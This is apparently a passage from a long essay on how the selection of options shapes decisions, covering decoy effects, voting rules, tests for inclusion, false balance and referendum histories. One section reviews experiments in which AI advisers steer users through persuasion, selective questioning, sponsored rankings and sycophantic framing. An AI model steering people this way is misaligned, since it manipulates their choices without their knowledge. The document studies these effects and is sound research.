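The attraction effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, acknowledge that researchers had documented dozens of cases in which a third option changed preferences between two others, but they suspect that this happens only when every feature of a product is given as a number, as with a toaster oven that scores 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. The effect did not typically occur when people tasted a drink, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room. They therefore question its practical importance. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 classes of product and 73 sets of options with a decoy, and only 11 of the attempts produced a reliable effect.

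Later work suggests that the kind of feature matters more than whether people read it or see it. In *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli*, Brendl et al. (2023) distinguish features that come in amounts, such as a bottle's volume, from features that don't, such as its colour. They found a robust attraction effect for features that come in amounts, among 4,602 adults and 237 people of college age. For features like colour, tested on 6,005 adults, the effect reversed, and the decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled.

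These experiments were about consumer products, so they are only indirect evidence about public policy. They suggest that a decoy is more likely to matter when a briefing compares traffic schemes in a table of costs and percentages than when it discusses fairness and the character of the city centre, because only the table closely resembles the successful experiments.

A longer list of positions may also change what readers believe about the world. People who estimate the probabilities of several listed events tend to spread them too evenly, so their estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) proposes that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under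 uncertainty*, a replication of earlier work by Fox and Rottenstreich, uses the example of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, starts from a probability of one half, while someone who compares Sunday with each of the other days starts from one seventh.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a weighted combination of the support a person sees for an event and a prior belief that ignores it. With *n* listed possibilities, we can write the estimate as

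*estimate* = (1 − *w*) × *evidence* + *w* × 1/*n*

where *w* is the weight on an equal split. Suppose a newcomer to the city has good evidence that 40% of residents want to keep access, but gives half the weight to an equal split. If a briefing lists two positions, "keep" and "restrict", she estimates 20% plus 25%, or 45%. If it lists "keep" and four kinds of restriction, she estimates 20% plus 10%, or 30%. Neither briefing has told her anything false about public opinion.

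Letting people express uncertainty doesn't seem to prevent partition dependence. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it even when people could give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. But estimating how common a position is differs from deciding which position is best, so partition dependence would change a vote only if people's choices depended on such estimates, for example because they didn't want to waste a vote on an unpopular position.

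### Experiments in which an AI selected the options

An AI adviser could use any of these methods, deliberately or by accident, in a separate conversation with each user. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed only an AI adviser's list of options and measured the effect, though several have changed something similar.

The closest study is *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name two options they were considering in a real decision, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some participants then talked with AI-generated versions of themselves who were 30 years older, had lived with one of the choices, and spoke in a clone of the participant's voice. One group met three older selves, one for each of the two options and one for an option the system had invented. For example,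 a participant torn between medicine and engineering who had said they loved teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering.

Of the 40 people in this group, eight (20.0%) ended up preferring the invented option. In the control group, whose members simply thought the decision over, one of 37 (2.7%) chose something other than their original two options. With so few people, the "seven-fold" increase is very imprecise. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adding an option from the effect of how it was presented, because the system portrayed each path as one that could turn out well and had a persuasive older self speak for it. When participants talked with two older selves, one for each original option, 34.2% switched, compared with 10.8% of the control group, even though both groups had the same options.

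Poonsiriwong and colleagues could not separate the two influences because they had no group that read about the third option without meeting anybody who had chosen it. They also measured only what participants intended to do. Still, the result makes it plausible that an AI system can lead people to seriously consider a new position. This matters because most worries about lists of positions concern what they leave out.

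*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly higher. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book.

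This suggests that an AI system's arguments can matter far more than the order of its list. But the experiment did not compare a list that included a book with one that left it out. Participants also rarely recognized which books the chatbot was promoting. On a score that gave zero to anyone who perceived no bias, their accuracy was 17.9% when the chatbot tried to persuade them and 3.6% when it only put those books first. An omitted position is presumably even harder to notice, because it never appears on the screen.

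An adviser can also steer by choosing which considerations to raise. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 simulated shopping cases. An AI shopping agent asked a simulated customer about her needs, and a language model then picked a product. The model picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions that targeted one attribute. The targeted questions made the choice worse in 12 cases and better in none. The products were the same throughout, so the effect came from which preferences the model had learned about. How far this applies to people is uncertain, because every shopper was synthetic and a real customer could mention the missing attribute unprompted.

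Two other experiments are less directly relevant because they study how an AI adviser talks about the options. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had 1,500 participants work through decisions in 30 domains and found that the model framed its advice in favour of what they were already inclined to do. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) had people rate the same options before and after talking to an AI agent.

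*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) isolates the effect of which options are compared, but only in a mathematical model. Without AI, consumers in the model compare the two products that a shopping platform hosts. With an AI assistant, they still compare only two products, but the assistant picks them from a range that also includes one sold elsewhere. Consumers choose according to what stands out in the comparison, so even an assistant that ranks individual products by the consumer's interests may not recommend the pair that leads her to the best choice. Similarly, an adviser that presents the two strongest positions may not be presenting the pair that leads to the best decision.

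Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. A chatbot would discuss "keep" and "charge" with half of a random sample, and "keep", "charge" and "close" with the other half, using the same tone and number of words for each position. Everyone would then rank all three positions on the same ballot. If the two groups ordered "keep" and "charge" differently, the list would have changed their judgement of positions that both groups had heard about. If they differed only in how they ranked "close", the list would mainly affect which positions people take seriously.

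### What limits steering

An adviser needs to know a lot about people's preferences before she can steer their decision reliably. Suppose she wants to keep access, which would lose to the charge 60 to 40, and she adds closure to the slate. Under plurality voting, access wins if closure attracts between 21 and 39 of the charge's 60 votes. If closure attracts only 15, the charge still wins, 45 to 40. If it attracts 45, closure wins, which is the result her own side likes least. An organiser who prints one leaflet for a whole city usually has to guess these numbers. An AI system that interviewed every participant before an assembly met, as Tessler and colleagues suggest, would have to guess much less.

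Participants can also add positions that the adviser left out. This guards against omission, but how well it works depends on the voting rule. If the adviser lists only "keep" and "close", closure wins. If a resident then has the charge added, the charge wins under pairwise majority voting, but under plurality voting keeping access wins, even though it is the last choice of everybody who wanted the charge added. Open nominations also let participants steer the decision, as the young Tideman did.

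Some voting rules make clones harmless, and Tideman shows why the alternative vote is one of them. When the counters eliminate one clone, its votes go to the remaining clones, so the last of them ends up with the same support however many there were at the start. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer consider rules that score candidates and eliminate them in rounds. They prove that single transferable vote, the general form of the alternative vote, is the only such rule that meets a version of the clone condition. With the 100 residents, keeping access can't win under this rule as long as the charge or closure is on the slate, because the votes of the 60 people who prefer both to the present arrangements end up with whichever of the two remains. But the slate still determines which of the two wins. With all three positions listed, closure wins, although 65 residents prefer the charge to closure.

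Tideman proposed another rule, called ranked pairs, to avoid this weakness. It accepts the majorities in two-way comparisons from largest to smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. For the traffic residents, it accepts the charge over closure by 65 to 35, then both over keeping access by 60 to 40, so the charge wins. Tideman showed in 1987 that the rule was independent of clones, except possibly in some cases involving ties. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, added a tie-breaking procedure that made it independent in those cases too. The rule can't prevent an adviser from leaving out the charge altogether, and it doesn't protect against decoys or compromise effects because it takes people's rankings as given.

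### Steering without intent

*V*(*S*, *P*) does not depend on the adviser's motives. An organiser might leave out the charge because she wants closure, because she thinks a charge is illegal, or because nobody on her advisory board mentioned it. The residents vote the same way in each case. Likewise, Tideman would still have won the election for treasurer if Charlotte's own friends had nominated her.

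It is especially hard to tell why an AI system favors some positions over others. When Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini the policy preferences of German voters, it hardly ever recommended two parties, Die Linke and the BSW. For just under 70% of voters, it chose the same party as a standard model based on experts' estimates of where the parties stand. The disagreements could come from the training data, from values the developers imposed, or from Gemini placing some parties differently than the experts did. The study did not measure whether anyone's vote changed, but almost never recommending a party is much like leaving it off the list.

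The philosopher Eugene Yu Ji argues that such influence often begins before anyone asks for advice. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026), he points out that AI systems turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score, and that these categories help determine which futures look realistic to people. He thinks this can happen even when people have many options. His argument is conceptual and gives little indication of how large the effect is, but it is a reason not to assume that a list is harmless because it is long.

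The motive matters for deciding whom to blame and what to fix. An organiser who steers the decision on purpose should lose control of the list, whereas one who overlooked a position may only need to consult more widely. Comparing an adviser's choices over many issues can help reveal intent, since honest oversights should not always favour the same side. This evidence is weaker for an AI system, because a skew in its training data could favour one side every time without anybody planning it.

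If residents rank the positions, anyone can check whether the slate affected a particular vote by removing each losing position in turn and recounting. They don't need to know the motive behind the slate. For the 100 residents under plurality voting, removing either the charge or closure changes the winner, which is a good reason to distrust the win for keeping access. This check isn't possible if ballots record only first choices. Tideman notes that under plurality voting, generally nobody can tell whether two candidates were clones, because voters never reveal their full rankings. Recounting also can't show the effect of a position that was never on the ballot, so somebody still has to ask people how they would have ranked it.

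## Tests for which positions deserve a place

An adviser who wants to know how people would rank a missing position must first decide which missing positions are worth asking about. There are at least six tests for this, and they often disagree. Suppose a city of 120,000 people has just finished a trial in which it closed the centre to cars, and an adviser is considering four candidates for her briefing:

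- The traffic claim, that the trial increased traffic across the city. Counters on every main road recorded a fall, but 40% of residents believe the claim and the opposition party repeats it.
- Permits. Every resident would get the same number of car trips into the centre and could sell any they didn't use. Several transport economists have published careful arguments for this, but only 1% of residents support it.
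- A street cap. Drivers who avoid the centre would use Canal Street, so its 60 residents want the city to limit traffic there before it closes anything. Nobody else has taken up the idea.
- Buses first. About 60% of residents want better buses before any restriction on cars, but no party proposes it.

### How many people hold the position

The simplest test is to include every position with enough support, which is roughly what Fishkin and Luskin mean by comprehensiveness. The adviser chooses a population, surveys it, groups similar answers and sets a threshold. She doesn't have to judge who is right, and anyone can check her work by repeating the survey. With a 10% threshold, the traffic claim and the buses-first position pass, while permits and the street cap fail.

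She does need a threshold, because somebody denies nearly every claim. A few people deny that the Holocaust happened, but that doesn't make it an open question. No survey result, however, can show that the threshold should be 10% rather than 5%. The choice of reference population, meaning the people whose views count, matters just as much. The street cap, for example, has the support of 0.05% of the city but of everyone on Canal Street. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three references that AI developers use (a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup) and argues that developers should state whose judgements define success.

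The main trouble with counting supporters is that popularity is poor evidence of truth. The traffic claim passes easily, although the counters contradict it.

### Whether evidence and argument leave it open

Philosophers of education have debated a similar question about when teachers should present an issue as controversial and when they should teach one answer. Michael Hand defended what he calls the epistemic criterion in 2008 and returned to it in *Revisited* (2026). Under this criterion, teachers should present a matter as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it that are not contrary to reason, regardless of how many people disagree.

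The argument for this test is that a teacher who presents a settled matter as open misinforms her pupils, even if she treats both sides politely. To apply it, an adviser would state each position precisely, look at the best evidence and arguments, and ask whether a well-informed person could still hold it. The traffic claim fails, but the street cap, putting buses first, and permits all pass, even though hardly anyone wants permits.

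Somebody still has to judge when the evidence has settled a question, and experts sometimes get this wrong. The BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011), which included an assessment by the geneticist Steve Jones, mentions Australian researchers who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. News organisations ignored the idea, which seemed eccentric, and the researchers later won a Nobel Prize. The criterion also excludes few policies, since reason alone rarely rules one out, and all twelve versions of the charge from the start of this discussion would pass.

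### Whether it is reasonable in Rawls's sense

The political philosopher John Rawls gave "reasonable" a mainly moral meaning. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to those terms if others do, and accept that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about deep questions. Fisher, Appel and colleagues draw on Rawls in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) when they suggest that an AI system could present all reasonable viewpoints on a political question.

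This explains why an adviser might owe a hearing to people she thinks are mistaken, because they will have to live under the same rules as everybody else. To apply this, she could ask whether a supporter could defend the position to those who would lose from it while treating them as equals. The three traffic policies pass this test, but a proposal to ban members of one religion from driving in the centre would fail, however popular it became.

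The traffic claim is harder to classify, since a fair-minded person can be wrong about traffic counts. Rawls expects citizens to rely on uncontroversial science when they argue about basic political matters, which weighs against the claim. But Fisher and colleagues note that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague, and they call any definition of a reasonable viewpoint contentious.

Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, criticises philosophers who would limit Hand's criterion to what politically reasonable citizens could accept. He argues that their view either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in dealing with them. The adviser faces a similar choice. She has to treat the traffic counts as open to dispute if reasonable people may reject them, but if rejecting them makes a person unreasonable, she is in effect using the epistemic criterion.

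### Whether its holders would bear the consequences

Many democratic theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This might matter for a slate in a case like Canal Street, where residents would live with the diverted traffic every day while most of the city would gain a little. A headcount doesn't measure how much each person stands to lose. The adviser could work through the likely effects of each proposal, find the people who would lose the most, and ask what they want.

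The broad form of the test excludes almost nothing, because traffic affects everyone in a city. If the adviser counts only people who would bear an unusually large share of the burden, only the street cap passes out of the four positions. She would therefore do better to use the test to add positions to a list than to create the whole list.

This test is also partly circular. Writing about who should have a vote, the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that the set of affected people depends on which decisions are possible. People on Canal Street have a special stake only if closure is an option, so an adviser who had already ruled it out would have no reason to consult them. Having a lot to lose also doesn't make a person's demand a good one. The owner of the city's largest car park would pass this test as easily as the people on Canal Street.

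### Whether parties and officials dispute it

Journalists often follow politicians in deciding what counts as a side. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that American news organisations "index" their coverage, matching the range of views they report to the range officials express in mainstream government debate. Daniel Hallin's 1986 book on the Vietnam War and the media divides the journalist's world into three spheres. Reporters see no need for an opposing view in the sphere of consensus, seek balance in the sphere of legitimate controversy, and ignore or condemn views in the sphere of deviance.

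Bennett and Hallin were mainly describing what journalists do, but there is a case for counting the positions elected officials hold as sides. These officials have won votes and can carry out what they propose, so a voter needs to know where they stand. An adviser can apply the test in an afternoon with party manifestos and council minutes.

Like the standard of "elite-level discussions" for briefing materials, this test excludes the "buses first" position, no matter how many residents support it. The traffic claim passes because the opposition party repeats it. A party can therefore make a refuted claim count as a side by continuing to repeat it.

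### Whether reliable sources give it weight

Under Wikipedia's policy on due weight, editors should represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. They should ignore how common a view is among the public or among themselves. An editor collects the sources, judges their reliability, estimates how widely they share each view, and leaves out the views of very small minorities. This lets strangers who disagree about politics settle an argument by pointing to published work.

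Permits would probably get a short passage because of the economists' articles. The traffic claim would appear, if at all, as a mistaken belief. The street cap would be left out unless a newspaper or researcher had written about it, and the buses-first position would be included only if someone had published the survey.

The policy shifts the choice of positions to whoever decides which sources are reliable and to the people who write those sources. If newspapers follow officials, as Bennett argued, an adviser who follows newspapers will leave out many of the positions that officials leave out.

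### A definition with two ways to qualify

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, combine two of these tests in a definition for AI systems. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, *or* if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The reasonable answers to a question *x* make up the set

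*W*(*x*) = {*y* : *y* is a reasonable answer to *x*}

which they name the Overton window. A model is "Overton-pluralistic" if it presents the whole window. Developers may add restrictions of their own, for example for safety.

The Overton window has a slightly different meaning in politics, where it is the range of ideas that the public treats as acceptable at a given time. Someone can consider permits a respectable proposal without ever intending to vote for them, so a position can be inside the political window with almost no supporters. Sorensen and colleagues come closer to this meaning when they suggest how to find the window in practice. Developers would survey a population, group similar answers, and then poll people again about which answers are reasonable, with a minimum level of support.

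The definition counts an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive evidence or substantial support, so it excludes only positions that fail both tests. Permits qualify on evidence, which looks like a good result. But the traffic claim qualifies on support, because 40% of residents back it, despite the evidence against it. Changing "or" to "and" would exclude both permits and the traffic claim. To keep permits and drop the traffic claim, the definition would need a third condition that excludes positions the evidence has refuted.

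Sorensen and colleagues may have intended something like this, since they introduce reasonable answers for questions with no established correct answer, but they don't state it in the definition. "Correct" also has the same weakness. If nearly everyone in the city believed the traffic claim, both it and the verified finding that contradicts it would count as correct.

The street cap, by contrast, rests mainly on a moral claim. Traffic models might show that cars would move to Canal Street, but they can't show that the peace of 60 people should come before the wishes of everyone else. Whether the cap has "suggestive evidence" depends on how loosely the adviser reads the phrase, so this definition gives small groups with such claims the least protection.

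*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that it is hard to say what counts as reasonable "and for whom", and proposes attaching each viewpoint to a social role instead of listing anonymous alternatives. A briefing could present the street cap as the position of the people who would live with the diverted traffic. This wouldn't settle whether to include the position, but it would show readers why the view of 60 people was given a paragraph.

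The table shows which positions pass, given a 10% threshold for support, the narrow version of the consequences test, and no press coverage of Canal Street.

| Test | Traffic claim | Permits | Street cap | Buses first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Evidence and argument | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable in Rawls's sense | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holders bear consequences | No | No | Yes | No |
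| Parties and officials | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reliable sources | No | Yes | No | If published |
| 2024 definition | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Each position passes at least one test and fails at least one. Hand's criterion and the practice of following officials lead to opposite results in all four cases. An adviser who already knew which positions she wanted could probably find a respectable test that selected them, so it matters whether she commits to a test before or after seeing the candidate positions.

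### What happens when a weak claim gets equal treatment

The traffic claim is the case with the most research behind it. False balance means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, looked for false balance in American reporting on global warming. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* published on the subject between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with the human contribution to warming, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation explained all of the warming. Another 35.29% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to the scientific consensus. Only 5.88% presented the human contribution alone,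 and 6.18% stressed the doubts about it.

In 1988 and 1989 most coverage stressed the human contribution to global warming, but balanced accounts predominated from 1990. Boykoff and Boykoff link this shift to the rise of a small group of well-publicised sceptics and to a change in who was quoted. Scientists were the most cited sources in 1988, but government officials, who often used the sceptics' findings, overtook them in 1989 and 1990. This looks like indexing, with a scientific claim becoming a side once officials took it up. The study measured only what newspapers printed, so it can't show what readers believed.

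In his review for the BBC Trust, Jones found the BBC's science coverage generally excellent, and a team at Imperial College London that analysed four alternate weeks of output in the summers of 2009 and 2010 found no significant factual inaccuracies. The BBC had already moved from presenting two sides to presenting a wider spectrum of opinion, but Jones's main complaint was that it sometimes gave tiny and unqualified minorities the same standing as a scientific consensus. He cites a survey from the height of the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, in which most people thought that equal media time for both sides meant equal evidence for both.

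Jones also compares two polls on climate change. In a 2008 survey of earth scientists, 97% of the specialists in atmospheric physics said human activity had contributed significantly to rising temperatures. In early 2010, fewer than half of the British public thought scientists agreed about this. False balance at the BBC may have contributed to the gap, but people also get their ideas from newspapers, friends and politicians, so the polls don't show how much.

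The Trust accepted his criticism and told programme makers to separate well-established fact from opinion, but not to exclude critical views. Some editors were less convinced. Helen Boaden, then director of BBC News, told Jones that when she reported on HIV from Africa, she was right to mention that some local people blamed witchcraft, because the belief was part of the story. Similarly, a briefing can report that 40% of residents believe the traffic claim without presenting the claim as one of the answers.

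### Experiments with paired experts

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, isolated the effect of balance, which neither the newspaper study nor the BBC review could do. Every participant received complete information about what the experts thought, and some then also saw two conflicting comments.

In the first set of experiments, American participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Critics had widely acclaimed five of the films and were divided on the other five. Participants in the balance condition also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. The excerpts made them distinguish slightly less sharply between the two kinds of film. In one version with 184 participants,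 the average estimate for the acclaimed films fell from 90.0 to 88.4. The effect was larger in a version that made participants rate each excerpt first, presumably because they had to read it properly.

A second study used real answers from a panel of leading economists. Each of 393 participants saw what percentage of the panel agreed with, disagreed with or were uncertain about one of four statements. The panel strongly agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on car efficiency, and 2% disagreed. The other two statements divided the panel. On one of these, 38% agreed that a minimum wage increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

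Adding one comment from each side made people perceive less agreement on the high-consensus statements and hardly changed their perception of the others. It also made people less likely to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. When people estimated how many of another 20 experts would agree, the difference in effect between the two kinds of statement was not statistically reliable. People may have understood the numbers fairly well and still come away with a weaker sense of consensus.

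Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a badly drawn Overton window could produce false balance, and they suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer. But Koehler's participants saw exact figures, and the paired comments still distorted their impressions. Other experiments he cites found that such information reduces the distortion, so it is worth including, though an adviser shouldn't assume that a percentage beside a refuted claim eliminates it.

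One possible explanation is partition dependence, since two comments encourage readers to start from an even split. Koehler suggests testing this by showing comments in proportion to expert opinion. He did not test scientific issues or subjects on which participants already had strong views. However, Northwestern University (2022) reports research finding that false balance on climate change can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus.

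### Separating facts from values

Most disputed issues involve both factual questions and questions about what matters, and a test that suits one kind may not suit the other. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers had a false-balance problem but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff conflated what the science says with what people ought to do. Boykoff and Boykoff had also examined 367 articles on how to respond to global warming. They found that 78.20% gave balanced attention to voluntary and mandatory measures, and they treated this as bias because scientists largely agreed that mandatory action was needed.

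The objection is a good one, because whether governments should force people to cut emissions depends partly on how much present cost they should accept to prevent future harm, and climate scientists have no special authority on that question. The 52.65% is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78.20%. Jones made a similar distinction for the BBC. He thought the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a group that cast doubt on man-made climate change, should be heard on policy, but he saw no reason to keep debating whether the warming was real.

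An adviser can do the same with the traffic trial. She can report that the counters recorded a fall in traffic and still fully present the views of people who oppose closure because it burdens disabled drivers or because they think the council shouldn't tell people how to travel. Those positions don't depend on the traffic claim, and their supporters may be better off without it.

Probably no one can divide facts from values in a completely neutral way. Sales figures are relevant to the claim that closure harmed local shops, but somebody has to decide whether "harm" means lower total sales, fewer small shops or fewer jobs. The evidence might refute the claim in one sense and support it in another. Somebody also has to decide how much evidence is enough. A shopkeeper who could lose her business may reasonably want stronger proof that sales will hold up than a resident who only wants quieter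 streets. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk.

Not all value questions are open either. Hand applies his criterion to moral claims as well as factual ones, and an adviser who treated every moral question as open would have to include a defence of slavery. So even after separating factual questions from value questions, she needs further judgement to decide where balance is appropriate.

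Still, some divisions are easier to defend than others. "Average daily traffic on the main roads fell during the trial" leaves much less to argue about than "the trial worked". If an adviser breaks an issue into specific claims like the first, and publishes a list of those she treats as settled, critics can challenge particular claims. Acceptance of the list by both supporters and opponents of closure is better evidence of fairness than her own confidence in it.

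### Whether the tests protect the status quo

Tests based on support or acceptability measure current opinion. Permits have few supporters partly because few people have heard of them, and an adviser who leaves them out for lack of support helps keep them unknown. Following officials adds another obstacle, because the parties may ignore an idea for their own reasons, such as the cost to their donors.

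Equal space doesn't fully correct this. Boykoff and Boykoff observe in a footnote that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than ideas that support the status quo, so equal time favours familiar ideas. A reader can understand "keep access as it is" in one sentence, but needs several paragraphs to see how residents would buy and sell trips. Fisher and colleagues add that taking no action or position implicitly favours the stronger side. An adviser who adopts the current range of respectable opinion is therefore not neutral.

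An adviser who is free to ignore these tests has more power over which positions are included. She could add the permits position because she likes it, leave out the buses-first position because she doesn't, or add an extreme position to split her opponents' votes. A support threshold favours familiar ideas, but that bias is predictable, and critics can check the result by repeating the survey. They have no similar way to check her judgment about which neglected ideas deserve attention.

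This is a good reason to keep some public test, but it doesn't justify relying on current support alone. An adviser could reserve a place for positions whose holders face unusually heavy burdens, or for policies with a serious published defence, as long as she announces the rule before knowing which positions will benefit. She could also measure support after people have heard the case for a position, as in a deliberative poll. If a random sample of residents read a page about permits and support rose from 1% to 15%, the original figure was mostly due to unfamiliarity. If it stayed at 1%, leaving permits out would do little harm. But she could afford to test only a handful of ideas this way, and somebody would have to choose them.

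## Who chooses the positions in referendums, broadcasting and citizens' assemblies

In public institutions, someone has to choose which positions are presented. Governments and legislators write the options on a referendum ballot, and editors decide which opinions a broadcaster airs. In a citizens' assembly, so many people take part in the choice that a member who notices a missing position may not know whom to ask about it.

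### Three referendums

Sweden held an advisory referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980. Six reactors were in service, and six more were finished or under construction. Parliament called the vote after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, according to *The Chernobyl plant*, a history page from the state-owned power company Vattenfall. Parliament also set the options, in a special law passed two months before the vote. Statistiska centralbyrån's official results, *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), give the text of the three options, which Swedes called lines, and the votes for each.

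| Option | Reactors | Closure | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line 1 | Up to 12 | As fast as the need for electricity allows | 904,968 | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Up to 12 | As line 1 | 1,869,344 | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | The 6 in service | Within ten years | 1,846,911 | 38.7% |
| Blank | – | – | 157,103 | 3.3% |

Lines 1 and 2 had the same text on the front of the voting slip. The back of the line 2 slip added promises, for example that national and local authorities would own the nuclear power stations and that the state would tax away excess profits from hydroelectric power. Line 3 also bundled policies together, combining closure within ten years with a ban on uranium mining and an end to reactor exports.

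All three lines ended with Sweden giving up nuclear power. Together they won 96.7% of the valid votes, but that figure doesn't measure support for giving it up, because people who wanted to keep it had no line of their own. They could vote for line 1, which set no date, hand in a blank slip or stay at home, and the count doesn't show how many did each. A month before the vote, Kälvermark (1980), in *Swedish Public Discussion on Nuclear Power*, reported that the leaders of all five parties in parliament had committed themselves to the three alternatives, which left no party there to demand a fourth.

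Observers disagreed about what the voters had decided. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memo from twelve days after the vote, reports that Swedes voted 58% to 39% to accept an expansion from 6 reactors to as many as 12. Abrahamson and Johansson (1980), in *Summary of the Swedish Nuclear Power Referendum*, complained that some American sources had misreported the result as a go-ahead for nuclear power. They took it to mean that Sweden would build no more plants and would have none running after about 25 years. Both readings are defensible, because the memo describes the effect of lines 1 and 2 over the next few years, while Abrahamson and Johansson describe the eventual effect. The 25-year figure also appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power*, but it is not in the text that voters had in front of them.

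Folkkampanjen, a Swedish anti-nuclear campaign, calls the referendum a demonstration of political manipulation, in which voters could choose between two "slow stop" lines and one "quick stop" line. But if the line with the most votes had won outright, having two slow lines would have helped the quick one, because similar options usually split the vote under plurality voting. Line 2 beat line 3 by only 22,433 votes, so if 11,217 people had switched from line 2 to line 3, line 3 would have come first even though 58% had voted for a slower closure. The campaign has a better case if line 2 drew people away from line 3 by looking like a compromise, or by giving left-wing voters a slow option that the Conservatives did not support, but the vote totals can't show whether either happened.

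Holmberg and Hedberg (2017) report in *The Will of the People?* that the vote led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010, and that in 2010 parliament decided to allow a new generation of reactors.

The Scottish and UK governments negotiated the options for Scotland's independence referendum. In early 2012 the Scottish government asked the public whether the ballot should also offer further devolution, meaning wider powers for the Scottish Parliament within the United Kingdom. The UK government wanted voters to choose only for or against independence, and the Edinburgh Agreement, which the two governments signed that October, provided for one question with two answers. The Electoral Commission, the UK's elections watchdog, tested the wording and had "Do you agree" removed from the start of the question, but it had no power to add an option.

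On 18 September 2014, 55.3% voted No to independence and 44.7% voted Yes. The result shows that most voters preferred the union to independence, but not what kind of union they wanted. Two days earlier, the leaders of the three main UK parties had promised Scotland more powers, so some people probably voted No in the hope of getting further devolution, which wasn't on the ballot. Further devolution might well have beaten both independence and the status quo in two-way votes, since it was the obvious second choice for people on either side. But a three-option ballot would not necessarily have been fairer, because if the No vote had split into about 30% for further devolution and 25% for the status quo, independence would have won a plurality vote with 44.7%.

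The 2016 referendum on the European Union raised a different problem, because several campaigns wanted to speak for the same side. Parliament set the question and its two answers, Remain and Leave. Under a law from 2000, the Electoral Commission could designate one lead campaign for each answer. If several applied, it had to choose the one that best represented those campaigning for that outcome. Three groups applied to lead the Leave side, and in April 2016 the Commission chose Vote Leave. Designation gave Vote Leave a spending limit of £7 million, ten times the limit for an ordinary registered campaigner, along with a public grant of up to £600,000, a free mailing to voters and broadcasts. The losing applicants could keep campaigning under the lower limit or ask a court to review the decision.

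Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%. With a margin that small, a different lead campaign could have changed the result, but nobody can show that it would have. The legal test for choosing a lead campaign measured how well an applicant represented other campaigners. It did not require the chosen campaign to cover the different forms that leaving could take. A voter who wanted to leave the EU but stay in its single market had to tick the same box as one who wanted to leave both.

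### The BBC's wagon wheel

Because broadcasters don't have to print a ballot, an editor can include a view that an earlier programme left out. In 2007 the BBC's governing body published *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*, a report on impartiality by John Bridcut. According to the BBC Trust (2013), Bridcut wanted to replace the traditional seesaw of left against right with a wheel of many opinions. He thought the BBC should include difficult views if people held them rationally and honestly, and if all views faced equal scrutiny.

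The BBC's 2010 guidelines committed it to ensuring that "no significant strand of thought is knowingly unreflected or under-represented". The commitment applies to the BBC's output as a whole over a suitable period, not to any single programme. No other British broadcaster had to make a similar commitment.

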